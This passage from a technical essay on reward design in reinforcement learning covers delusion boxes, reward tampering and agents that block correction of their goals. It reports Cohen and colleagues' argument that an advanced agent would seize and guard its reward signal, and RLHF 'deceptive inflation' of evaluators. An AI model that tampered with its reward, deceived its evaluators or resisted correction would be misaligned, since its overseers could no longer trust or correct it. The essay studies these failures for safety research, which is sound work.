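1. The expected return of a policy π under R is the sum of γᵗ⁻¹E[R(sₜ)] over all steps t, where the expectation is over the hidden states and histories that π can produce.
2. By the law of total expectation, an average equals the average of its conditional averages. Hence E[R(sₜ)] is the sum, over all histories hₜ, of P(hₜ | π) × E[R(sₜ) | hₜ], which is E[R̃(hₜ)].
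3. Replacing each E[R(sₜ)] with E[R̃(hₜ)] turns the expected return under R into the expected return under R̃.

The proof also needs R̃ to be the same function for every policy, which holds because the history includes the actions. The joint probability of a history and a sequence of hidden states is a product of factors from the world and factors π(a | h) from the policy. The policy depends only on the history, so its factors are the same for every sequence of hidden states compatible with that history, and they cancel when we condition on it. If the record left out the actions, it would be "wall" whatever the robot did. The chance that the child is safe, given that record, would then be 0.9 for a robot that shuts the gate and 0.5 for one that doesn't, and no single function could return both numbers for the same record.

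With the actions included, R̃ is 0.9 for "shut the gate, see the wall" and 0.5 for "leave it open, see the wall", so the robot shuts the gate. Like a blindfolded parent, it acts on a belief about what the action will do. Armstrong's observation that only the average utility of the worlds sharing a history matters depends on the same identity. The blindfold objection therefore succeeds against rewards on observations alone, but not against rewards on histories.

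R̃ is harder to compute than R. R may be as simple as "is the child safe?", while R̃ requires the designer or the agent to infer the probabilities of hidden states from everything that has happened so far. Kosoy warns that a general-purpose learning algorithm, which doesn't exploit the special form of R̃, may therefore need far more computation.

### What experience cannot settle

The designer's prior is built into R̃. Suppose the latch is broken, so the gate swings wide open whenever the robot shuts it, and the child's true chance of staying safe is then only 0.3. If the prior ignored this possibility, R̃ still gives 0.9 for shutting the gate. The robot receives 0.9, sees the wall, and does the same the next day. An ordinary reward signal would have been lower than the robot expected, but R̃ is computed from the mistaken belief and can't correct it.

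A better prior would help only if the robot could observe something relevant. If it could hear the child crying in the lane, and its prior gave a broken latch some probability, Bayes' rule would bring R̃ closer to the truth. When two possible worlds produce the same observations whatever the agent does, experience cannot change their relative probabilities.

Kosoy shows how this blocks learning even when nothing irreversible can happen. In a version of the example, the robot has two switches, one of which heats the child's room. It thinks each switch is equally likely to be the right one, and it never observes the room. R̃ is therefore 0.5 for either switch every day, while a robot that knew the right switch would get 1 every day.

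The usual measure of such a shortfall is regret, the difference between an agent's expected return and that of a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. The robot's regret is 0.5 per day forever under R, but 0 under R̃. This is because R̃ scores the reference agent's choices with the original uncertainty too, so both agents get 0.5 a day. Replacing R with R̃ preserves the value of every policy, but regret no longer shows that the robot has failed to learn something important.

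Kosoy's remedy is to restrict what a reward may depend on. Alice cares about people whose health somebody could measure, which differs from caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence made no difference to anything anyone could observe. To separate the two cases, Kosoy defines an "instrumental state" by the probabilities it gives to all future observations under every possible way of acting. Hidden states that agree on all these probabilities count as one instrumental state and must have the same reward. In the switch example, a warm room and a cold room are the same instrumental state, so this condition rules out the reward for heating.

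The reward must also be continuous and affine. Affine means that the reward of a mixture of two instrumental states is the weighted average of their rewards. This comes from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. An agent can't distinguish an even mixture of two instrumental states from a fair coin toss between them, so it should value the mixture and the coin toss equally.

Kosoy proves that a reward is continuous and affine exactly when an experiment can measure it. The experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually and that yields a score whose average equals the reward of the state in which it began. The agent need not run the experiment often, and running it may lower the agent's reward. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box, using levers on the outside. Opening a shutter lets the agent see inside but also makes the machinery ruin the paperclips.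 To have paperclips, the agent must leave them unseen nearly all the time, but it can open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do.

An agent can learn to do well with such a reward if the experiment also takes a bounded time on average and no mistake is irreversible. Kosoy's theorem further assumes that the agent can see a label for the current state, though it may not know what the label means. For example, a robot that sorts balls by weight may see which are gold and which are silver without knowing which metal is heavier until it weighs one. The learning algorithm picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, runs the experiment, and repeats. Its average loss per step shrinks towards zero as the discount factor approaches 1.

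The gate meets the first condition if the robot can go and look for the child. But the ban on irreversible mistakes excludes much of what parents worry about, including their own deaths. Kosoy describes a bodyguard robot that can stop an assassin's bullet only with its own body. If a destroyed robot receives the same "dead" signal forever, all deaths lead to the same instrumental state and have the same reward, whether or not the robot saved anyone. A reward R̃ with a fixed prior can distinguish a useful sacrifice from a useless one, because it scores the robot's last action by the person's estimated chance of survival. But the robot can never learn whether that estimate was right. Kosoy suggests that an adviser who already knows which risks are worth taking might solve this problem, but leaves the proof to future work.

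### Agents that can change what they see

So far the robot has had no influence over its camera. Suppose now that it can cover the lens. The camera points at the child and, when uncovered, accurately shows whether the child is safe. The robot gets a reward of 1 for an image of a safe child. Shutting the gate earns 0.9 on average, but taping a photograph of the child over the lens earns 1. The reward function looks sensible, and it would work well for a robot that could not cover the lens. Turner, in *against rewards over observations*, concludes more generally that alignment is a property of a reward function in an environment, not of the reward function alone.

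Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this problem for idealised agents modelled on AIXI. Each agent receives its observations through a "delusion box", which it can program to replace observations from the world with any others. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box, assuming that each has explored enough to become confident that the box exists.

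- The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of its observation. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ its average reward without the box. Using the box brings at least p per step on average. Not using it brings at most p × r̄ + (1 − p), even if the world would be perfect without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not before. With r̄ = 0.5, that is 2/3.
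- The goal-seeking agent judges from its observations whether it has reached its goal, and its utility of 1 for success halves with each step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal takes ten steps and the box can display the right observations in three. Using the box is worth at least p/8 and reaching the goal is worth 1/1,024, so the agent uses the box once p exceeds 1/128.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to show something predictable and stops making errors.
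- The knowledge-seeking agent, which does best when it is surprised, has little use for the box. It wrote the program, so the output teaches it almost nothing, whereas the world outside can still prove it wrong.

Ring and Orseau call most of these results "statements" supported by "arguments", because the arguments are not full proofs. The result for the reinforcement-learning agent is the most secure, since it depends only on the two inequalities.

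They then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that sets the box to show zero reward. The reinforcement-learning agent gets 1 per step while its code survives and 0 afterwards, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent that wants only to preserve its code. It can forge the reward and leave the rest of its observation intact, so it can keep watching for danger. The goal-seeking agent usually has to replace its whole view of the world, so it may first seek safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats before it uses the box.

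Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. A knowledge-seeking robot would keep its camera clear, but it would find a child in danger at least as interesting as a safe one, so a parent would have little reason to trust it with the child.

### Utility over a learned model

R̃ already gives the robot no reason to tape the photograph over the lens. If the robot does so, that action is part of its history, and the image is no longer evidence about the child. With the gate open, R̃ is 0.5 however happy the child in the photograph looks, while shutting the gate gives 0.9.

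Hibbard builds an agent on this principle but replaces the fixed prior with a model that the agent learns from experience. The agent looks for the program q that best explains its history h, with shorter programs favoured. The utility of the history is then an average over the hidden states z in that model:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z).

The designer can't write u_q in advance because the agent hasn't learned its model yet. Instead, the designer supplies a description, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and the agent matches this description to something in the model after learning it. Until then, the agent follows a temporary utility function that makes it explore.

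In one of Hibbard's examples, a switch takes a random value every fourth step and otherwise stays as it is. The agent sees the switch unless it chooses to override its own observation, and it scores 1 whenever its previous action matched the switch. An agent that watches the switch can predict it on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it scores (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875 on average. The table adds an agent whose utility depends on the observation rather than on the switch itself.

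| | Watches the switch | Overrides its observation |
|---|---|---|
| Utility defined on the observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| Utility defined on the switch in the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent with the first utility makes its observation match its last action. An agent with the second keeps watching, because blinding itself would force it to guess. In another of Hibbard's examples, the variable that matters never appears in the agent's observations. The agent infers it from two variables it can see, and has to keep looking because the world departs from its usual pattern about 1% of the time.

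In both cases the agent keeps its view clear because information helps it to act. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer has this reason, since it can predict everything without observing. It would then neither gain nor lose by deluding itself.

Matching the description to the model is a bigger difficulty. The description may fit nothing in the model, or several things, and a designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write one. The agent's model can also be wrong. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, and replies that agents with models that bad will fail in simpler ways than by deluding themselves. This is a fair reply for errors that experience can expose, but some models differ and still predict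 the same observations. The agent has to choose between those by program length, and the shorter program may not describe the right switch for the child's heating.

### Protecting the reward function itself

A robot that leaves its camera alone might still edit the program that calculates its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish these two kinds of interference in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Taping a photograph over the lens is "RF-input tampering" (RF stands for reward function) because it corrupts the information the function receives. Editing the program is "reward function tampering". They cite a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score. Neither kind of tampering includes finding an unintended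 way to score well under an intact function.

Diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects can be used to analyse an agent's reasons for acting. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. If a design breaks every such chain, the agent has no reason to influence that thing, however capable it becomes. An unbroken chain shows only that such a reason is possible.

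In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter use the running example of a grid where an agent earns 1 per step for each diamond in a goal area and loses 1 for each rock. Pushing one diamond to the goal would earn the agent 1 per step, but if it could rewrite the program so that rocks count as +1, pushing two rocks there would earn it 2. They recommend "current-RF optimization", in which the agent judges every possible future by the reward function it has now. The future with two rocks then scores −2, so the agent has no reason to make the edit. Hibbard explains in similar terms why a person might refuse methamphetamine. Addiction would make the person stop valuing health and family, which is a bad outcome by the values the person has now.

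The same reasoning can make an agent resist correction. If the designers realise that they wanted rocks after all and try to change the program, an agent that values diamonds can foresee that it would stop collecting them, so it has a motive to block the change. Hibbard proves a version of this result, in which an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement, as judged by its present utility, never changes its utility function. Everitt and colleagues count blocking an update as tampering too. The motive disappears if the agent plans as though its function will never change, because it then expects to go on collecting diamonds whether or not it blocks the update.

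Uncertainty about values gives an agent a positive reason to accept correction. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed "value learners", which have a set of possible utility functions and a rule for updating their probabilities from experience. *value learners and wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. An action's value is an average over possible futures and over utility functions, where each function U has the weight it would have in that future:

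value of a history h = Σ P(U | h) × U(h).

Suppose the drone gives "deliver to work" a probability of 0.6. Setting off immediately for the workplace is worth 0.6. Waiting for a message that will settle where to deliver is worth 1, minus a penalty for the delay. If the penalty is less than 0.4, the drone prefers to wait for the message, even though it may change what the drone pursues.

This works well as long as P(U | h) is a true conditional probability about a fact that the drone can't change. The law of total expectation then guarantees that the average of P(U | h) over possible futures is 0.6 whatever the drone does, so it can't plan to become more confident in the easier delivery. A careless updating rule lacks this guarantee. If the drone counts "fine" as proof of whichever address it has just suggested, and its owner politely says "fine" to everything, it will suggest the nearer address.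 Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, study the risks for agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it.

### When the reward is a message about the goal

Many designers would prefer to send a reward when things go well and let the agent work out what the reward was for, rather than describe the goal themselves. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would take control of its own reward, because it can never separate the reward signal from what the signal is meant to represent.

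Suppose the child's parents send the robot a 1 on each evening when the child is safe and a 0 otherwise. The robot considers two hypotheses. On one, its goal is the child's safety. On the other, its goal is the arrival of a 1. Every past evening fits both. Let w be the probability it gives to the second hypothesis. Shutting the gate is worth 0.9 on either. Shutting the gate and also forging the message is worth

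0.9(1 − w) + w = 0.9 + 0.1w.

So if the robot gives up less than 0.1w by forging the message, it should do so, even if it still thinks that safety is probably the goal. The forgery also produces evidence about the goal. If a forged 1 arrives on an evening when the child is missing, the safety hypothesis predicted a reward of 0 and the message hypothesis predicted 1. A robot that treats the number it receives as its true reward will conclude that the message was always the goal. Cohen and colleagues stress that no observation can refute this conclusion, because every reward the agent has received came as a message.

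The argument assumes that the agent is at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about its environment, and that it plans rationally about what is worth finding out. It also assumes that the agent does not begin with a strong bias towards the intended goal, and that testing the two hypotheses takes little effort. Finally, the agent's actions must be varied enough that some plan for seizing the reward exists, and it must be able to outwit the people who would try to stop it. In an article for The Decoder, a news site about AI, the same researchers conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent. An agent that controls its reward still has a reason to guard that control, and it could always use more resources to slightly reduce the chance of losing it.

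Critics can reject the assumption about bias. A designer who builds in a description of the goal, as Hibbard proposes, tries to make w tiny. If w is one in a million, forging is worthwhile only if the agent gives up less than one ten-millionth of the value of a safe evening to do it. The agent still has a motive to forge, but it may be too weak to matter if forging is difficult. A designer can also restrict what the agent can do, which challenges a different assumption. This suits a chess program better than one with access to the internet.

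Another reply is that a trained model may not pursue reward. Training uses reward to adjust the model's parameters, but the finished model may have goals that aren't about reward, or nothing that should be called a goal. Cohen discusses this objection in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The objection limits the argument to agents that plan for reward, and whether trained models do so is an empirical question.

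Cohen and colleagues consider several ways to avoid the problem, but have concerns about each. An agent could look only a short way ahead, imitate people, avoid risks, infer its goal from human behaviour, or choose at random among fairly good actions rather than take the best. Looking only a short way ahead can also prevent useful behaviour. A robot that cares only about the next minute won't spend a month plotting to seize the message system, but it also won't teach the child to swim.

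This argument is part of why Wyeth and Hutter give AIXI a utility function instead of a reward signal. The change helps if the function scores the estimated state of the child, but a function that scores the camera's images would still make the photograph worthwhile.

### Whose observations should count?

Bowling and colleagues distinguish between subjective and objective goals. When the goal is the agent's own, the reward has to come from the agent's own history, because the agent has no other information. A blindfolded parent is in this position and can do no better than act on R̃. But the babysitting robot's goal belongs to the parents, so the reward should reflect what they can find out, and they can look in on the child while the robot faces the wall.

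Bowling and colleagues extend their Markov reward theorem to this case by replacing the agent's observations with the designer's, which may include the agent's actions. The designer can discount the rewards before sending them, so the agent only has to add them up.

This only moves the problem to the parents, who don't see everything either. Suppose they watch a video feed from the garden and have no record of what the robot does. They assume that it leaves the camera alone, so they give 1 whenever the feed shows a safe child. A robot that plays them a recording of a safe child gets 1 every time, even though the gate is open and the child is safe half the time. R and R̃ are no longer equal because the parents' record leaves out the robot's actions. What an image implies about the child now depends on the robot's policy, and the parents have assumed the wrong one.

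The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people can judge a model only by what they see of its work. In Filan's 2024 interview, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons discusses two ways this can go wrong. "Deceptive inflation" is behaviour that makes the evaluator think things are going better than they are, such as playing the recording. "Overjustification" is spending effort on looking good that would have been better spent on the task. For example, a robot that sends the parents a reassuring picture every minute takes time away from watching the child, even if the pictures are honest.

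If the parents' record includes the robot's actions, they can score the recording at 0.5 and remove its appeal. This is a good reason to compute a reward from logs of what an agent did as well as its results, and to use sources that the agent can't alter. But this approach requires the parents to understand what each action does to the evidence. A log entry that reads "adjusted camera settings" doesn't help someone who doesn't know that the adjustment replaced the live feed.

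The parents could also send the robot evidence instead of a reward. A message that the child was safe at six o'clock can raise the robot's own estimate of the child's safety, and therefore R̃. The robot gains nothing by forging the message, because its history would include the forgery and the message would then not be evidence about the child. This works only if the robot already treats the message as evidence about the child when it arrives, so the parents have to specify what the message refers to before they send it.

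## Which changes to a reward leave the agent's behaviour the same?

Many different choices of reward numbers express the same preference. Abel and Ho compare this to an active and a passive sentence that describe the same event. Two rewards may make the same policies optimal, or they may also rank all policies in the same order. Even then, an agent that is still learning may behave differently under each.

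### Scaling and shifting

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every policy's expected return by that constant, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative constant reverses the ranking.

Adding a constant k to every reward adds k(1 + γ + γ² + …) = k/(1 − γ) to the return if the interaction never ends. If it always lasts n steps, the sum stops after n terms. In both cases every policy gains the same amount, so the ranking again stays the same. The same two changes can be made to a utility function under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but for rewards the second depends on the interaction lasting equally long under every policy.

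### Bonuses for progress

Designers often want to add a reward that varies instead of a constant. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a distant goal, it may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so the designer adds smaller rewards along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, can change which policy is best.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that moves along a row of places towards a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, doing this forever gives more total reward than reaching the goal.

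This happened when Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Language models can find similar loops. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes how models scored on each reasoning step can get a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that the reward in such training rose quickly while the models' answers became repetitive and less accurate. One remedy in the 2024 paper is to use the difference between the scores of adjacent steps as the reward. Most of the scores then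 cancel, and later extra steps add nothing to the return.

### Potential-based shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell used the same kind of cancellation in 1999 to make shaping safe. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives a number to each state, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. For an agent that sees only observations, the state can be its whole history. Over an endless interaction, the discounted sum of these additions is

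(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes, as it did for rewards built from a utility over histories, and after T steps it equals γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Unlike in that case, the first term goes to zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

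In the bicycle example, suppose the potential rises by 3 with each place. Without discounting, a move back now subtracts an extra 3 from the reward, so going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

With γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 0 to a potential of 3 adds 2.7 to the reward. Moving back subtracts 3 one step later, which is worth 2.7 after discounting, so the two cancel. If the designer left γ out of the added reward, the first move would add 3 and the second would still subtract 2.7 after discounting, so the round trip would gain 0.3.

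Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an added reward that preserves the optimal policies for all possible environment transitions and original rewards must be potential-based, apart from scaling.

If adding a term to a reward preserves the optimal policies whatever the original reward is, it also preserves the ranking of all policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves this by starting with a reward of 0 everywhere. Every policy is then optimal and must remain optimal after the term is added, so the term gives every policy the same return. Adding it to any other reward therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount.

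A loop can earn shaping reward. For example, if the potential is −10 everywhere and γ = 0.9, every step around a loop earns −9 + 10 = 1. Looping still brings no advantage, because shaping adds this same constant to the reward at every step, whatever the policy.

### Agents that can end the interaction

Adding a constant to the reward can change the ranking when the agent influences how long the interaction lasts. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions, where the reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 and never ends the interaction. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent chooses it, the interaction has a 50% chance of ending before the reward arrives.

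The safe policy of always choosing action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Always choosing action 2 yields its reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so that policy has a lower value, 2(1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

If the designer subtracts 3 from every reward, action 1 gives a reward of −2 and action 2 gives −1, so the two policies are worth −2 × 1 = −2 and −1 × 1/3 = −1/3. The dangerous policy is now better because it soon stops the negative rewards. Subtracting any number greater than 0.5 reverses the order.

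An agent's return counts nothing after the interaction ends. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an agent that maximises expected return therefore values every policy as if the end were a state with reward 0 forever. This makes ending the interaction bad if all other rewards are positive and good if they are all negative. Martin et al. also show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death when rewards are never negative and some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it seeks death whenever it can.

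Designers can choose another value for the end, and their choice affects which policy is better:

| Rewards for actions 1 and 2 | Reward per step after the end | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |
| −2 and −1 | 0 | −2 | −1/3 |
| −2 and −1 | −3 | −2 | −7/3 |

Subtracting 3 from the reward leaves behaviour the same if the designer also subtracts it from the steps after the end, because every policy then loses exactly 3. A potential must also change every policy's return by the same amount. It must therefore be 0 once the interaction has ended, because otherwise policies that end at different times or in different places could gain different amounts.

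Wyeth and Hutter also consider an agent that treats the steps after the end as unknown and assumes they will bring the lowest possible reward. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so this agent would prefer action 2. In their general version of AIXI, the designer has to give a utility to histories that end and to those that go on forever.

The same issue arises in practice. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus for every step can lead an agent to delay finishing its task.

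### What can behaviour reveal about a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward from its behaviour, can't always find a single answer because several rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much an observer could learn about the reward from unlimited data of various kinds in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state.

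That freedom allows a change they call redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. For example, the bird whose three levers release seeds with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 gets a reward of 1 for seeds. A second bird with the same levers gets nothing for seeds, but when no seeds come out, it gets 9 if it pressed lever 1, 1 if it pressed lever 2 and 3/7 if it pressed lever 3. Its average rewards are 0.1 × 9 = 0.9, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3, the same as the first bird's. Every policy therefore has the same expected return for both birds.

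Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for a fixed environment in which the agent can reach every state. Two rewards rank all policies, including randomised ones, in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential-based shaping and redistribution.

Many more rewards share the same optimal policies. If the bird always presses lever 1, an observer learns only that lever 1 has the highest average reward, and can't tell whether lever 3 is nearly as good or far worse.

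A bird that sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about its rewards than one that always picks the best lever. In a common model of noisy behaviour, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's expected return minus that of the best action, and β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. With β = 5, the bird presses lever 1 about 7.4 times (e²) as often as lever 2 and about 20 times (e³) as often as lever 3. An observer who knows β can calculate the gaps of 0.4 and 0.6 from these ratios. If β is unknown, the observer can't tell a careful bird with small rewards from a careless one with large rewards.

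The observer may also ask someone to compare histories. For the noisy sources in the table, suppose that the observer knows how noisy the choices are:

| What the observer sees | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisy behaviour | Shaping, redistribution |
| Choices between lotteries over complete histories | Scaling, shaping |
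| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of histories | Nothing |

Rewards for steps that can never happen always remain unknown. For complete histories and lotteries over them, the unknown potential must also be the same in every starting state, or it would affect comparisons between histories that start in different states.

Comparisons rule out redistribution because they can separate lucky results from unlucky ones. Asking whether "lever 1, seeds" is better than "lever 1, none" distinguishes the two birds. Comparisons without noise reveal less than noisy ones, since they give the order but not the sizes of the gaps.

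How much the remaining uncertainty about the reward matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues find that most data sources are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, but noiseless comparisons are not.

Two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another. If lever 1 jams and releases seeds only half the time, its average reward falls to 0.5 for the first bird and rises to 4.5 for the second. They prove that redistribution can give an action any average reward in the new environment if the probabilities of its results have changed. This result relies on the reward depending on the next state. An observer can reduce the ambiguity about an agent's reward by watching it in several environments, since the two birds would act differently once the lever jammed.

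These results all assume that the observer has the right model of how rewards lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any model of people will be completely right. For example, most models assume a constant discount factor and indifference to risk, and psychologists have evidence against both.

### Agents that are still learning

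Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but it can greatly affect how an agent learns. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of each action in each state and update these estimates after every step. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that shaping has the same effect on such a learner as adding the potential to its initial estimates. The potential therefore acts as a first guess, which the agent gradually replaces as it gains experience.

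Learning is easy when the potential of each state equals the highest expected return from there. Klassen points out that every state then has a value of 0 after shaping. The best action has an average reward of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the agent no longer has to look ahead. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad guess at these returns can slow learning without limit, because it can steer the agent away from the states it needs to explore.

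*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example in which an agent has to cross a grid, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal or falls into lava. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, as a fraction of the starting distance, except that it is 0 at both endings. Halfway across, a step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12, while a step into the lava earns 0.5. The discounted total of the shaping rewards is 1 whether the agent reaches the goal or dies, so shaping doesn't make dying a better policy. But an agent that has not yet learned which rewards come later gets a large reward for stepping into lava.

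Adding 1 to the potential everywhere except at the endings removes this incentive without changing the ranking of policies. The step into the lava now gives a reward of −0.5, and the step forward still gives about 0.11. The final step onto the goal also becomes less attractive, because its shaping reward falls by 1.

### The best reward for a limited agent

A designer may get better results by giving an agent a reward that differs from the designer's own measure of success. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues call that measure fitness, by analogy with evolution. For a given agent and a range of environments, they search for the reward that leads to the highest average fitness over the agent's lifetime.

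In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when it is on the same square. Fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird learns a model of its world by counting what has followed each action, and always acts on the best plan according to that model. But the model is built as if the bird's current observation contained everything relevant, so it leaves out which corridors the bird has just checked and predicts worms where the bird has found them before.

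The researchers considered rewards with two parts. One part pays for eating. The other pays 1 − 1/c for an action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation, so it encourages the bird to do things it has not done recently. Scaling both parts together makes no difference to this bird, so the search only had to cover their relative weights and signs. The results are averages over 200 random sequences of worms:

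| Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

A bird rewarded only for eating usually gets stuck and eats about one worm in its life. A bird with no reward moves at random and eats about 60. With the best reward the researchers found, the bird keeps checking the corridors systematically and eats a worm about every 24 steps. A bird that could remember which corridors it had checked would eat one about every nine steps.

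In their other experiment, an agent lives in a 6 × 6 grid with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens the box, the food escapes unless the agent eats it on the next step. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes contain food only in the second half of its life. Fitness is the amount of food it eats.

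The researchers tested 54,000 rewards based on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In the version with delayed food, the best reward gave the agent 0.5 for having just eaten if both boxes were open, and 0.3 if only one was. It subtracted 0.05 for most steps when the agent was hungry, but only 0.01 when the agent had just opened a box. The agent therefore played with the boxes before they contained any food, and had learned to use them by the time the food arrived. It ate more over its lifetime than an agent with the best reward that depended only on eating. Some other rewards led agents to keep both boxes open for longer, but those agents spent too little time eating.

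Even adding a constant to the reward affected how well the agent did in this experiment. The best reward that depended only on eating gave a small negative number to every hungry step. For an agent that learned perfectly, 0 would have worked just as well. But this agent's initial estimates were close to 0, so a small penalty made everything it had tried look worse than what it had not tried, which encouraged it to explore. The researchers presume that this is why rewards of exactly 0 for hungry steps did much worse.

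Potential-based shaping could not replace these rewards. Its effect fades as the agent learns, but the foraging bird has to keep exploring all its life. Shaping also preserves the policy that is best according to the bird's model, and the bird gets stuck when it follows that policy.

A reward that differs from fitness can help because the agent is limited. Singh and colleagues say that an agent with enough time, a good enough learning algorithm and an adequate description of its state could learn to maximise fitness from a reward for fitness alone. They cite a similar argument about evolution by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the world would do best by caring only about its number of descendants, but an agent that understands less benefits from also valuing things like food and sex.

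## If every behaviour maximises some reward, does reward maximisation predict anything?

A designer usually starts with a goal and looks for a reward that will lead an agent to achieve it. An observer can also start with any behaviour and write down a reward that the behaviour maximises.

Any policy π is optimal for some reward function. One such function gives, after each history, a reward of 0 for every action that π might take and −1 for every other action. No reward is positive, so no policy has an expected return above 0. Since π never takes a penalised action, its return is exactly 0, and π is optimal. Skalse and colleagues give this proof for rewards that depend on a state and an action, and credit a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and others with a version for histories.

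If π is deterministic, any policy with some chance of behaving differently has a negative expected return, so only π's behaviour is optimal. If π sometimes chooses at random, every policy that takes only actions π might take has the same expected return. The construction handles one policy at a time, and no Markov reward can represent certain rankings of several policies. But because the construction works for any single policy, someone who watches a bird and reports only that it maximises some reward has given no information about what the bird did.

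### Which rewards are allowed?

The proof needs a reward that depends on the agent's actions. The babysitting robot's camera faces a blank wall, so no reward on observations alone can make shutting the garden gate its only best policy. Leaving out actions also limits which policies a reward can favour when actions do affect what the agent observes. Suppose the bird's reward depends only on whether seeds come out. Lever 2 has the middle chance of releasing them, so always pressing it is optimal only if the bird earns the same reward with or without seeds.

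That exception is an even simpler way to make any behaviour optimal. If the reward is always 0, every policy has the same return, so every policy is optimal. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward trivial, and it predicts nothing about behaviour. The reward built from π does predict exactly what π does, but the observer had to know π already to write it down.

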